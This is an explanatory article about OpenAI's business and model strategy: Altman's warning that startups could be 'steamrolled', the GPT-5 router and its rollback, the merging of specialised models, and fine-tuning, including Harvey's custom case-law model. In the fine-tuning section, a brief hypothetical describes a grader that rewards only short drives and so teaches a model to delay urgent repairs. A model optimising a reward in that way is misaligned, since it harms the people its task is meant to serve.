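# Sam Altman and OpenAI on one general model and startups being "steamrolled"

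## What Altman told startups in 2024

OpenAI is an American company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its strategy relies on general models, each of which can handle many kinds of task, from conversation to code. Consumers and office workers pay for ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in November 2022. Software companies pay for the API, which lets their programs send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. The API came before ChatGPT. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled opening it around June 2020, partly because nobody at the company could work out what product to build with GPT-3, then its current model. He remembered only a few copywriting services becoming real businesses using the API at that stage. By GPT-3.5, he counted perhaps eight workable categories.

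An application startup builds its product on a base model, which is a model that another company trained. The startup adds an interface, instructions, a customer's documents, and checks on the output. Developers call the products that add the least "wrappers". Özgür Oğul Koca, a Turkish entrepreneur interviewed in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's GPT store might not have killed the company* (2023), built one in about ten days.

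By early 2024 founders were waiting for GPT-5, which might do on its own whatever they had added to existing models by hand. OpenAI had already alarmed them in November 2023, when it released its own tool for making custom chatbots at DevDay, its developer conference. The newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence noted that people on X kept asking afterwards how many AI startups OpenAI had killed.

### The 20VC interview

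Harry Stebbings, a venture capitalist who hosts the podcast 20VC, raised that worry with Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in London. He released the conversation on 15 April 2024 as *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on The Future of Foundation Models*. Stebbings told them he was not investing in any application-layer AI companies because he had seen OpenAI release products that wiped out a whole industry.

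In the transcript of 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, Altman answered that startups had two strategies. The first was to assume that the model would not get better and build "all these little things on top of it". The second was to assume that OpenAI's models would keep improving at the same pace. It seemed to him that 95 percent of the world should be betting on the second, yet a lot of startups had chosen the first. The 95 percent was a loose figure for what people ought to do, and Altman cited no count of startups.

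Altman defined OpenAI's "fundamental job" as making the model and its tooling better with each iteration. When it does that, founders post memes complaining that OpenAI killed their startup. His test for whether a startup was in danger was whether a reasonable observer would still see a point in its product if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*, a company that builds only on what GPT-4 can do should expect GPT-5 to overtake it if the leap is that large. Altman said OpenAI would steamroll such a company "not because we don't like you" but because it has a mission.

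The clip that opens the episode is harsher than the full conversation. It goes straight from "our fundamental job" to "we're going to steamroll you" and omits the condition about GPT-5. In the full conversation, Altman immediately adds that a "giant set of startups" would benefit from a much better GPT-5.

Stebbings asked how an investor could tell the two groups apart. Lightcap suggested asking a company whether a 100-fold improvement in the model would excite it. He said OpenAI could usually tell already, because some companies kept asking when the next model was coming and wanted to try it first, while others never asked. Altman said that a startup building a medical adviser had shown him that morning where the model was underperforming, and had told him which further businesses it could open if certain scores rose by a certain amount.

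Two invented companies show how the tests sort products. One sells a tool that checks a model's reading of invoices. The model misreads 20 invoices in every 100, and the tool catches three-quarters of the errors, so a customer with 100 invoices a month gets 15 corrections. At $300 a month, each correction costs $20. The next model misreads only 4 in 100, an improvement that doesn't require OpenAI to work on invoices specifically. The tool still catches three-quarters of the errors, but the customer now gets only 3 corrections a month, at $100 each.

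The other company files building-permit applications for small builders at $200 each. The model completes 40 of every 100 alone, and staff finish the other 60 at a cost of $150 each. That leaves the company $11,000 of the $20,000 in fees. If the next model completes 90 alone, the company keeps $18,500 and can take on harder applications. Its founder would be among those repeatedly asking Lightcap for a release date.

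In the second example, though, a model that can complete 90 out of 100 applications for the company can probably do much the same for a builder with a ChatGPT subscription. The company keeps its margin only if builders are also paying for something else, such as its record of how each town's officials have ruled or its willingness to take responsibility for mistakes. Lightcap's question identifies products that improve along with the model, but not whether customers will still need a company between them and the model.

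### Is the warning true by definition?

Altman's warning has little content if it means only that a bet on models staying the same loses when they improve. *What do startups get wrong about ai?*, a newsletter essay for founders, makes this complaint in response to a later clip in which Altman repeats the argument. It calls the framing condescending and asks who in their right mind thinks the technology has peaked.

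The best reply is that founders make the bet through how they spend their engineering time, whatever they believe. A team that spends six months on a correction layer for GPT-4 needs GPT-4's errors to last long enough to make the work worthwhile. The essay partly concedes this when it says that founders get too tired, or too caught up in details, to watch where the technology is heading.

Altman's warning also depended on a forecast that could have turned out wrong. Speaking to students that spring, in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he said that GPT-5 would be "smarter in the general sense", not just better in one subject or on one test. If OpenAI improved its models one field at a time, a founder could safely build patches for the models' weaknesses in a neglected field. The newsletter essay recommends something close to that, a "long tail" of unglamorous uses that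 OpenAI will not care about for years. On Altman's view, OpenAI does not need to care about them, because a model that reads and reasons better will also be better at tasks such as handling invoices.

Each of them is probably right about a different kind of gap. General progress in models reduces the need for products that make up for weak reading or reasoning, even in obscure trades. A product that gives the model facts it has never had, such as a supplier's unwritten payment terms, can survive a lot of that progress.

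### Absorption, competition and withdrawal

"OpenAI killed my startup" can describe three events. The model may become able to do what the startup's feature did, as happened to the imaginary invoice checker. OpenAI may release a rival product. Or it may withdraw something the startup depends on, such as a model, a service or a permission.

Startups' fear in November 2023 was mostly about rival products from OpenAI. Cloud Wars described many of that year's wrappers as just custom interfaces that query OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's new GPT Builder let people make similar products without writing code. These "GPTs" were versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. According to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, Altman made one on stage that gave startup advice based on a lecture he had once given. GPT Builder hurt Koca without any need for a smarter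 base model, and he told Fast Company Middle East that he had been waiting for it to happen. Another founder in the same article, Daniel Habib, refused to call it a massacre. He thought anyone smart had already moved on, since nobody was going to build a better chat interface than ChatGPT. Aspiring for Intelligence was even less alarmed, recalling that founders at Amazon's annual cloud conference used to groan at each new Amazon product because it seemed likely to end someone's company, though most did not.

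Wrapper makers worried from the start about losing access to OpenAI's models, because the company could cut them off whenever it liked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it abruptly removed older models from ChatGPT, and Altman admitted to Platformer that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". That change affected ChatGPT users, but in May 2026 OpenAI also began to close the self-serve platform that business customers had used to train its models further on their own examples.

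Altman's warning in April 2024 was about better models absorbing startups' products. He called improving the model a "fundamental job", and both his test and Lightcap's depend only on how a better model affects a product. But Stebbings had asked about competition from the products OpenAI kept releasing. Altman's phrase about making the model "and its tooling" better blurs the line between improving the model and releasing products, since GPT Builder was also tooling. He also told Stebbings that the base model would not be what sets AI companies apart in the long run. If so, OpenAI has good reason to compete with application startups in the layer above the model.

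The distinction matters to a founder because each risk needs a different defence. Building a business that benefits from better models protects against absorption, but not against a rival with hundreds of millions of users. Being able to switch to another supplier's model helps protect against withdrawal.

### The advice after April 2024

At the next DevDay, in October 2024, Altman took questions alongside Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer. Latent Space published the transcript as *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). Asked about the next big challenge for startups that use AI as a core feature, Weil gave a sharper version of the April advice. He said a product built around what the model already does well will soon feel old, so founders should build for what it "can just barely not do". Early adopters will tolerate the flaws, he said, and when the next model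 arrives the startup will be the first to have a product that works.

Weil admitted that finding this boundary is hard. Founders have less information than OpenAI's staff, and he said even the staff do not always know whether the next model will succeed at a task 90 percent or 99 percent of the time, a difference that changes what kind of product one can build. When a corporate customer asked him for 60 days' notice of launches, he replied that he wanted that too.

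Altman's own answer covered what the April tests left out. He said that a technology almost never makes a startup, though it is tempting to think it does. A founder with an amazing new service must still follow "the normal laws of business", by which he meant building a strategic position and an advantage that lasts or accumulates. The permit company needs both once its customers can draft their own applications. Altman also told those who feared competition from OpenAI that its own products would only ever be a "small, narrow slice" of what people build.

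Stebbings interviewed him again that autumn. The episode page, 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), is dated 4 November and lists a question about what startups should not build because OpenAI will steamroll them. The evidence for his answer is thinner. According to the machine-made summary in Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), he repeated that patches for small shortcomings would matter less as models improved, and said that founders, many of whom had once bet against better models, were now mostly betting on them. A separate summary of the episode, 20VC's *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements* (2024), also includes the point about patches and adds that he favoured AI products for a single profession or field, such as tutors, lawyers and engineers who design with CAD software. If he did say that founders had changed sides, he was giving an impression unsupported by a survey. It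 would also mean that the April warning applied to far fewer founders within seven months.

In May 2025, at an event run by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, the investor Alfred Lin asked how the founders in the room could stay out of OpenAI's way and "not be roadkill". Altman replied that OpenAI wanted to be people's "core AI subscription", offering ever smarter models through a few key surfaces, possibly including new devices and something like an operating system. He added that there would be "a ton of other stuff to build". Lin took this to mean that founders could do everything except be the core AI subscription. Altman said anyone who could make a better one was welcome to do so.

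This is more useful to founders than the April answer because Altman named some areas that OpenAI means to hold, though he left their limits vague. He told the Sequoia Capital audience that OpenAI was probably not yet thinking about the products it would build the following year, and that it had not worked out what its platform for other companies should look like. When someone asked why OpenAI would still keep an API in ten years, he said he hoped everything would merge into one thing, with users signing in to other companies' services through OpenAI. A startup that accepted this arrangement would reach more customers but would also have more to lose if OpenAI withdrew access.

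In January 2026 OpenAI held a public question-and-answer session for developers. According to Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), Altman told founders to ask whether their company would be happy or sad if GPT-6 were wildly impressive. He had asked the same about GPT-5 in a clip that *What do startups get wrong about ai?* examines. In the clip, the happy founder runs an AI tutor that suits sixth-graders now, eighth-graders after the next model and eventually PhD students. The sad founder works hard to get today's model barely working for a single history class, with a human correcting its facts. The essay calls the tutor a bad example because school tutoring is a large, data-rich market that OpenAI might want for itself. Altman's question has the same gap as Lightcap's, since a founder can be delighted by GPT-6 and still lose customers to ChatGPT.

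In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded that April at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, Collison asked about the view that AI labs will take over the businesses built on top of them. "I think some of them do want that," Altman said. "We don't." He said he would be happy for OpenAI to be a low-margin infrastructure provider, so long as it was huge and growing fast, though he did not yet know how to get there. He added that smarter AI was making it easier to switch between suppliers. If that holds, losing access to one supplier would do a startup less harm.

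OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to ChatGPT subscribers and API developers within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman's message to founders that week was optimistic. He told Axios (2026) that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", and described a man who had used an earlier model to write software for a tiny niche in an industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. He did not dwell on the fact that those customers, and any competitor, can use the same AI.

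Altman also sells the models. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* points out that OpenAI needs people to believe this story, and that nobody has shown how many such businesses last a year or what they earn. The newsletter essay suggests a different motive, that discouraging a startup costs OpenAI less than outcompeting or buying it later. Either way, a founder who follows Altman's advice waits for OpenAI's next release and pays to use it.

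Altman's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt his reassurances than his warning, however. The warning about steamrolling went, if anything, against his interest, because a company that sells an API gains nothing by scaring off the people who build on it, and the investor he was talking to in April 2024 had already given up on application startups. His remarks about the giant set of startups that will be happy and the narrow slice, and his "We don't", deserve more skepticism. A founder can run the test without trusting Altman by recording the cases where the product fails today, trying them on every new model from every supplier, and asking customers what they would still pay for if every case passed.

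## GPT-5 and the merging of OpenAI's models

On 12 February 2025, ten months after the 20VC interview, Altman posted OpenAI's plans for GPT-5 on X. *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the text. Altman admitted that the company's range of models had become complicated and wrote that he wanted AI to "just work". "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he added, referring to the ChatGPT menu where users choose a model. He wanted to return to "magic unified intelligence".

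OpenAI then had two lines of models. The GPT models, such as GPT-4o, started answering immediately. The o-series, such as o1 and o3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long internal draft, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Users had to know which kind a question needed, and the names were little help. By that summer the menu offered both GPT-4o and o4-mini, which had similar names but belonged to different lines.

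Altman said GPT-4.5 would come next and be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5 would then combine the two lines in a system that could use all of OpenAI's tools and "know when to think for a long time or not". It would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer ship as a separate model. Free users would get GPT-5 at a standard level of intelligence, and subscribers would get higher levels.

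In 2024 Altman had described GPT-5 to students as a smarter model, but the name now referred to a combination of technologies. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, saw the post as positive spin on "what looks like a major retreat". Marcus argued that more data and computing power alone had not been enough to produce GPT-5, which he called elusive. GPT-5 came out soon afterwards, but he was right that the plan no longer relied on scale alone.

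OpenAI abandoned parts of the roadmap within about two months. It released o3 separately in April after all, along with GPT-4.1, another model without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-4.1 as a specialised model that excels at coding.

Some people on the forum did not hate the model picker. One commenter quoted users who had learned what each model was good at and chose accordingly, including one who planned work with o3 and carried it out with a rival company's model. Another predicted that GPT-5 might give worse answers than GPT-4.5 whenever the system chose a weaker model to save computing power.

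### How GPT-5 worked at launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, it was one product made of several models, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls "one unified system". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document from the same day, lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which handled harder ones. Each had a smaller "mini" version. A router chose which model answered each message.

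The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer would need tools such as web search, and the user's explicit requests. OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

Suppose a user asks for another word for "cheerful". The message is simple and needs no tools, so the router passes it to gpt-5-main, which answers immediately. She then pastes in three loan offers, asks which would cost least if she repaid it after four years, and adds "think hard about this". The router passes this message to gpt-5-thinking because the question is complex and because OpenAI gives that phrase as an example of explicit intent. The model works through the calculations in its chain of thought and corrects mistakes before answering. If she had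 already reached her usage limit, the mini versions would have handled both messages.

Without that phrase, the loan question might have gone to the fast model, and she would not have known whether the slower one would have done better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, while gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly. Paying users could avoid being sent to the fast model by selecting GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

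The system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and the new mini models as successors to the older small models. The two old lines therefore continued as separate models under one name, though OpenAI wrote that it planned to combine their abilities in a single model "in the near future".

Altman had promised that GPT-5 would be a system in the API too. Instead, developers got direct access to gpt-5-thinking, its mini version and an even smaller "nano" version, and routed requests themselves. For example, a company that sorts customers' emails could send every message to nano and pass only the disputed refunds to the full model. This suited developers who wanted control, and they had already been told in a reply in the forum thread that they would keep it.

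### Users get the picker back

OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT without a transition period, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted. Old chats with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several other models would open in GPT-5, and chats with o3 would open in GPT-5 Thinking. When GPT-4o users protested, Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". By 12 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to the model picker for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

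OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that such reductions can make users less satisfied. A model that does better on OpenAI's tests can therefore still disappoint people who liked the old one, though this doesn't prove that they missed the flattery. OpenAI also offered four preset personalities at launch, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

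Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router for users' anger but suggested that routing might still be the future of AI. OpenAI soon let people bypass the router. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes the new menu, where only Auto let the router choose. Altman expected most users to want Auto.

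OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, an update made the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, equally good at handling them. From then on, OpenAI sent such messages to Instant, even if the user had picked a different model without reasoning.

The router's biggest setback came that December, when OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, following a report in Wired, cites a release note dated 11 December, under which these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning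 models from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months, but it had also hurt the number of daily ChatGPT users.

Gizmodo's headline attributes the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on people's expectation that faster means better. The explanations are compatible, because reasoning takes more time and computing power. If the figures are right, OpenAI was paying more for answers that made some people use ChatGPT less. The training signals it had named might not have revealed this, since preference and correctness can only be measured once an answer has arrived, which excludes people who gave up waiting.

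Users' preference for faster responses also led OpenAI to shorten the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026. By March, thirteen months after Altman's post, paying users could again choose for themselves, with Instant, Thinking and Pro in the model picker. *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows automatic switching as an option in a settings menu.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had announced GPT-4o's retirement 15 days earlier, arguably too little time to count as "plenty of notice".

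### The single model arrives, in part

Throughout this period the fast model and the reasoning model stayed separate. In March 2026 they had different version numbers, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI merged its Instant and reasoning models for Plus and Pro subscribers on 6 August 2026, a day less than a year after GPT-5 launched. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that "the same model now powers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning". A slider sets how much thought goes into each response. OpenAI wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking longer, without a change of tone or style. Free users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button for harder questions.

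Subscribers therefore did get a single model for their ordinary chats, but not for all of ChatGPT. A different version of GPT-5.6 Sol ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Work, the part of ChatGPT that produces documents and spreadsheets. The promised system would also have known when to think for a long time, but users decide that themselves with the slider.

The arrangement has changed little since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list GPT-6 Sol for paying users' chats and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. The Pro setting still switches to another model, GPT-6 Astra.

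### General models replace the specialised ones

OpenAI was also merging models that it had trained for particular kinds of work, most clearly in coding. In September 2025 it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, and advised people to use ordinary GPT-5 for everything else. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first to combine the two training programmes. A month later OpenAI put that model's coding abilities into GPT-5.4, a general model. By September, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* was presenting one model as the state of the art in computer use, browsing, professional work, software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

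The best record of this change is OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists models leaving the API and their suggested replacements. It includes 15 models that OpenAI shut down on 23 July 2026. For 12 of them, OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Sol or the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Those 12 are five coding models, two for web search, two for long research reports, one for operating a computer, and two chat variants. The other three are audio models, for which it suggests newer audio models.

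The count is slightly too high because it includes chat variants, which were never specialised in a field. Without them, there are ten models. The suggested substitutes are only OpenAI's advice, and they don't prove that Terra searches the web as well as the search models did. OpenAI tells developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results, speed and cost before switching. Still, the list shows that OpenAI no longer thought these jobs needed their own models.

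OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but only three for a specialised variant.

General models do not last long either. OpenAI plans to remove both the original GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after GPT-5's launch. In August it suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for both, but by November it had changed that to GPT-6.1 Sol.

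### What OpenAI still sells separately

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's newest general models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. The range also includes two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced option and Luna as the fast, affordable one, but Astra has since taken the top position.

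The prices below are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The Astra and Sol prices come from Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, and the Terra and Luna prices come from the software company Zapier. The release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions.

| Model | Released | Price to read | Price to write |
|---|---|---|---|
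| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | $1 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Writing the same amount of text costs 80 times as much with Astra as with Luna, which is a strong reason to keep several sizes, however general each model becomes. A company that labels millions of short messages does not need Astra if Luna labels them correctly. The router once chose the model for ChatGPT users, but the choice now depends on a subscription, a setting or a developer's code.

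Audio and images also have their own models. OpenAI released two image models, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, in November. But it is merging some of its speech models. In January 2027 it will retire several that only read text aloud and direct developers to a model for live spoken conversation. ChatGPT's voice mode combines a specialised model with a general one. GPT-Live conducts the conversation and, since September 2026, has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions.

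OpenAI also still trains at least one model for a single field. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November 2026, introduces a model that finds exploitable weaknesses in software and develops fixes, within limits that the researcher sets. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as an Astra model, so OpenAI built it on its general model rather than as a rival to it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had presented Astra itself as the state of the art in cybersecurity.

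OpenAI may keep some models separate partly so that it can give vetted users models it would not offer to everyone. A model that finds exploitable weaknesses is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and OpenAI plans to expand access to defenders it trusts. Similarly, labs doing life-sciences research must apply for OpenAI's approval to use a model called GPT-Rosalind.

### The cost of generality

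At the town hall for developers in January 2026, Altman explained why GPT-5.2 wrote worse than an older model. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. "We have limited bandwidth here," Altman said, "and sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. Wilkins also cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found GPT-5.2 flatter in tone and worse at translation, though one reviewer's impression is weaker evidence than Altman's admission.

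Yet Altman told the same audience that he expected the future to be mostly "very good general purpose models". The two statements are consistent if the problem was how OpenAI had divided its effort. He did not claim that a model good at coding must write badly, and on his account OpenAI could fix the writing in a later release while keeping the gains in coding.

Merging the models does change who is harmed when OpenAI neglects a skill. If OpenAI had sold separate models for writing and coding, writers would have kept the old one and been no worse off. With a general model, they got a new default that was worse for them, along with coding improvements that many would never use. Paying users could still find GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT's settings in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would remove the model on 27 June. A startup can build a product around a skill that OpenAI neglects, but Altman's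 warning about being steamrolled applies as soon as OpenAI works on that skill again.

Some conflicts are harder to resolve through more work on the model because people want different things from it. Someone who asks whether it will rain on the ride home wants two sentences, while someone who asks for a plan to move a company's database wants every step. A good enough model could tell these requests apart, and OpenAI designed the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol to adjust its level of detail to the question. But OpenAI had tuned the update for everyday chats, so it left Work and Codex on another version, also called GPT-5.6 Sol.

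## Fine-tuning and custom models, from launch to closure

While OpenAI was merging its own specialised models into general ones, it was also selling customers a way to make new specialised models. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A prompt or an uploaded document changes only the context, which is the text and data that accompany a request.

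OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. It promised the same for GPT-4 that autumn and described the service as a way to customise "our most advanced models". It added fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024 and for the reasoning model o4-mini in May 2025.

### Examples and graders

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and ideal answers. Suppose a property manager wants every tenant's repair message turned into one line that her scheduling software can read. She writes 60 pairs. In one, the message is "Water's been coming through the bathroom ceiling since last night, flat 4B" and the answer is "plumber | urgent | 4B". She uploads the file, and OpenAI's system goes through it several times, adjusting the model's weights to make answers like hers more likely. OpenAI keeps the weights and gives her the name of her private version of the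 model, which she uses in her API requests.

If each pair is 200 tokens long and the system goes through the file three times, she pays for 36,000 tokens of training. At the GPT-4o launch price reported by CoinGeek, $25 per million tokens, that comes to 90 cents. OpenAI said at the time that "a few dozen examples" could be enough. Her time is worth far more than that, because she has to write consistent answers, set some aside for testing, and decide what to do with messages that fit no category.

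In return she gets a consistent format and a much shorter prompt. If each request used to carry 1,000 tokens of instructions and sample answers, it might now need 200. The shorter prompt costs less as long as the tuned model's price per input token is less than five times the original model's. Microsoft's *Unlocking business value with fine-tuning* also lists faster responses as a benefit.

Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where the customer can recognise a good answer but not write one. The customer supplies requests and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* explains that the model produces several answers to each request, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the property manager has nine jobs and one plumber, her grader could give points for fixing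 leaks early and for short drives. If three proposed schedules score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, training pushes the model towards the one that scored 0.9. A grader that rewarded only short drives would teach the model to delay urgent repairs to save driving.

The main burden of fine-tuning is maintenance. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to maintain, because the work must be redone for each new base model. The customer also relies on OpenAI to keep a nonstandard model running. In the forum thread *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a developer reported that every request to a set of fine-tuned models in production began failing one evening, while the standard versions still worked.

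### The April 2024 expansion

OpenAI had announced custom models at DevDay in November 2023 for customers who needed more than the self-serve platform. OpenAI staff adapt or train each model for a single organisation. The company expanded the programme on 4 April 2024, eleven days before Stebbings released the interview with Altman's "steamroll" warning.

OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes two levels of help. In assisted fine-tuning, OpenAI's technical staff help prepare data and tests, and use training methods that the API does not offer. For a fully custom-trained model, OpenAI also changes earlier stages of training. It recommended this option for organisations with millions of examples or billions of tokens of their own data.

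The announcement includes a customer for each kind of service. The job site Indeed used the self-serve API to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to write explanations of why a job suited a particular person. Tuning shortened its prompts by 80 percent, and Indeed went from sending under a million of these messages a month to about 20 million. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI's staff for several weeks to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The tuned model was 35 percent better than ordinary GPT-4 at summarizing conversations and 33 percent better at recognizing what customers wanted, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The third customer was Harvey, a startup that sells AI tools to law firms.

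These success stories come from OpenAI, which was selling the service, and they compare tuned models with the base models available at the time. OpenAI did not report how much of SK Telecom's gain a better prompt would have achieved. Indeed's saving is easier to believe, but a large enough price cut on the base model would have saved it as much.

OpenAI predicted from such cases that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models" for their industry, business or use case. By then thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the API, so the forecast extended an existing trend.

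### Harvey's case-law model

Harvey's founders, the lawyer Winston Weinberg and the AI researcher Gabe Pereyra, wanted a model that would answer a client's question from case law and cite its sources. According to OpenAI, they first tried both fine-tuning through the public API and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context. Retrieval could answer simple questions, but Weinberg said this was little use to most attorneys, who go to case law for "ammo" for an argument. GPT-4 reasoned well but lacked enough legal knowledge.

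The two companies therefore trained a custom model on case law, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. OpenAI changed every stage of the training process and used feedback from attorneys in the later stages.

Harvey tested the custom model by showing lawyers from 10 of the largest law firms its answers beside GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answers 97 percent of the time. OpenAI also reported an 83 percent increase in factual responses, and Weinberg said every sentence was supported by the case it cited.

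A 97 percent preference is hard to dismiss, but Weinberg's explanation makes it slightly weaker evidence. He said the lawyers usually chose the custom model because its answer was longer and more complete, with more of the relevant cases. Harvey could have asked GPT-4 for longer answers too. The 83 percent figure has no published baseline. If it refers to the share of responses that were factual, GPT-4's share cannot have been above about 55 percent.

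Harvey soon tried to repeat the approach. It built a tax model for a global professional services firm and trained it on the firm's internal data. Pereyra told Microsoft that Harvey was starting to do the same with many law firms.

General models then caught up with Harvey's systems on its own test. In 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* ranked its proprietary models ahead of the leading general ones and reported that they produced 74 percent of an expert lawyer's finished work. By May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven general models, including three from OpenAI's competitors, beat the Harvey system it had originally tested. Harvey had adapted all seven to its own software but no longer had to work on their basic legal reasoning. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores for unadapted models rose from 60 percent to 90 percent between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 generations.

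Harvey has not identified the overtaken system as the case-law model, and BigLaw Bench covers a wide range of legal work, so the custom model may have kept an advantage in the research it was built for. In February 2026 Harvey was still assembling a set of American case-law problems that current models handled badly. But by then several suppliers sold the general reasoning that had once set Harvey's system apart. In the OpenAI article that celebrated the custom model, Pereyra had advised founders to take on harder versions of problems so that a better model would not solve them "as a side effect".

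### Altman's preference for context

Altman agreed that people would want personalized AI, but he expected to provide it mostly without changing a model's weights. In the April 2024 interview with 20VC, he said the model with the lasting advantage would be the one "most personalized to you", which has a person's "whole life context" and connects to everything else they use. He thought OpenAI should concentrate on base models at the time because they were improving so quickly.

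Altman was more explicit at the Sequoia Capital event in May 2025, when an audience member asked whether training models for particular applications was just a "band aid". His ideal was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". The context would hold every conversation, book and email in a person's life, or all of a company's data. "The model never retrains, the weights never customize," he said. He said OpenAI could not build this yet and called everything else a compromise. All the data used for Harvey's case-law model would take up 1 percent of such a context.

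Asked about academic researchers, Altman also said that OpenAI did "some custom partnerships" but that people usually just wanted a better general model, so OpenAI tried to put about 90 percent of its effort there. That rough figure suggests OpenAI was not planning for a future in which most organisations train their own versions.

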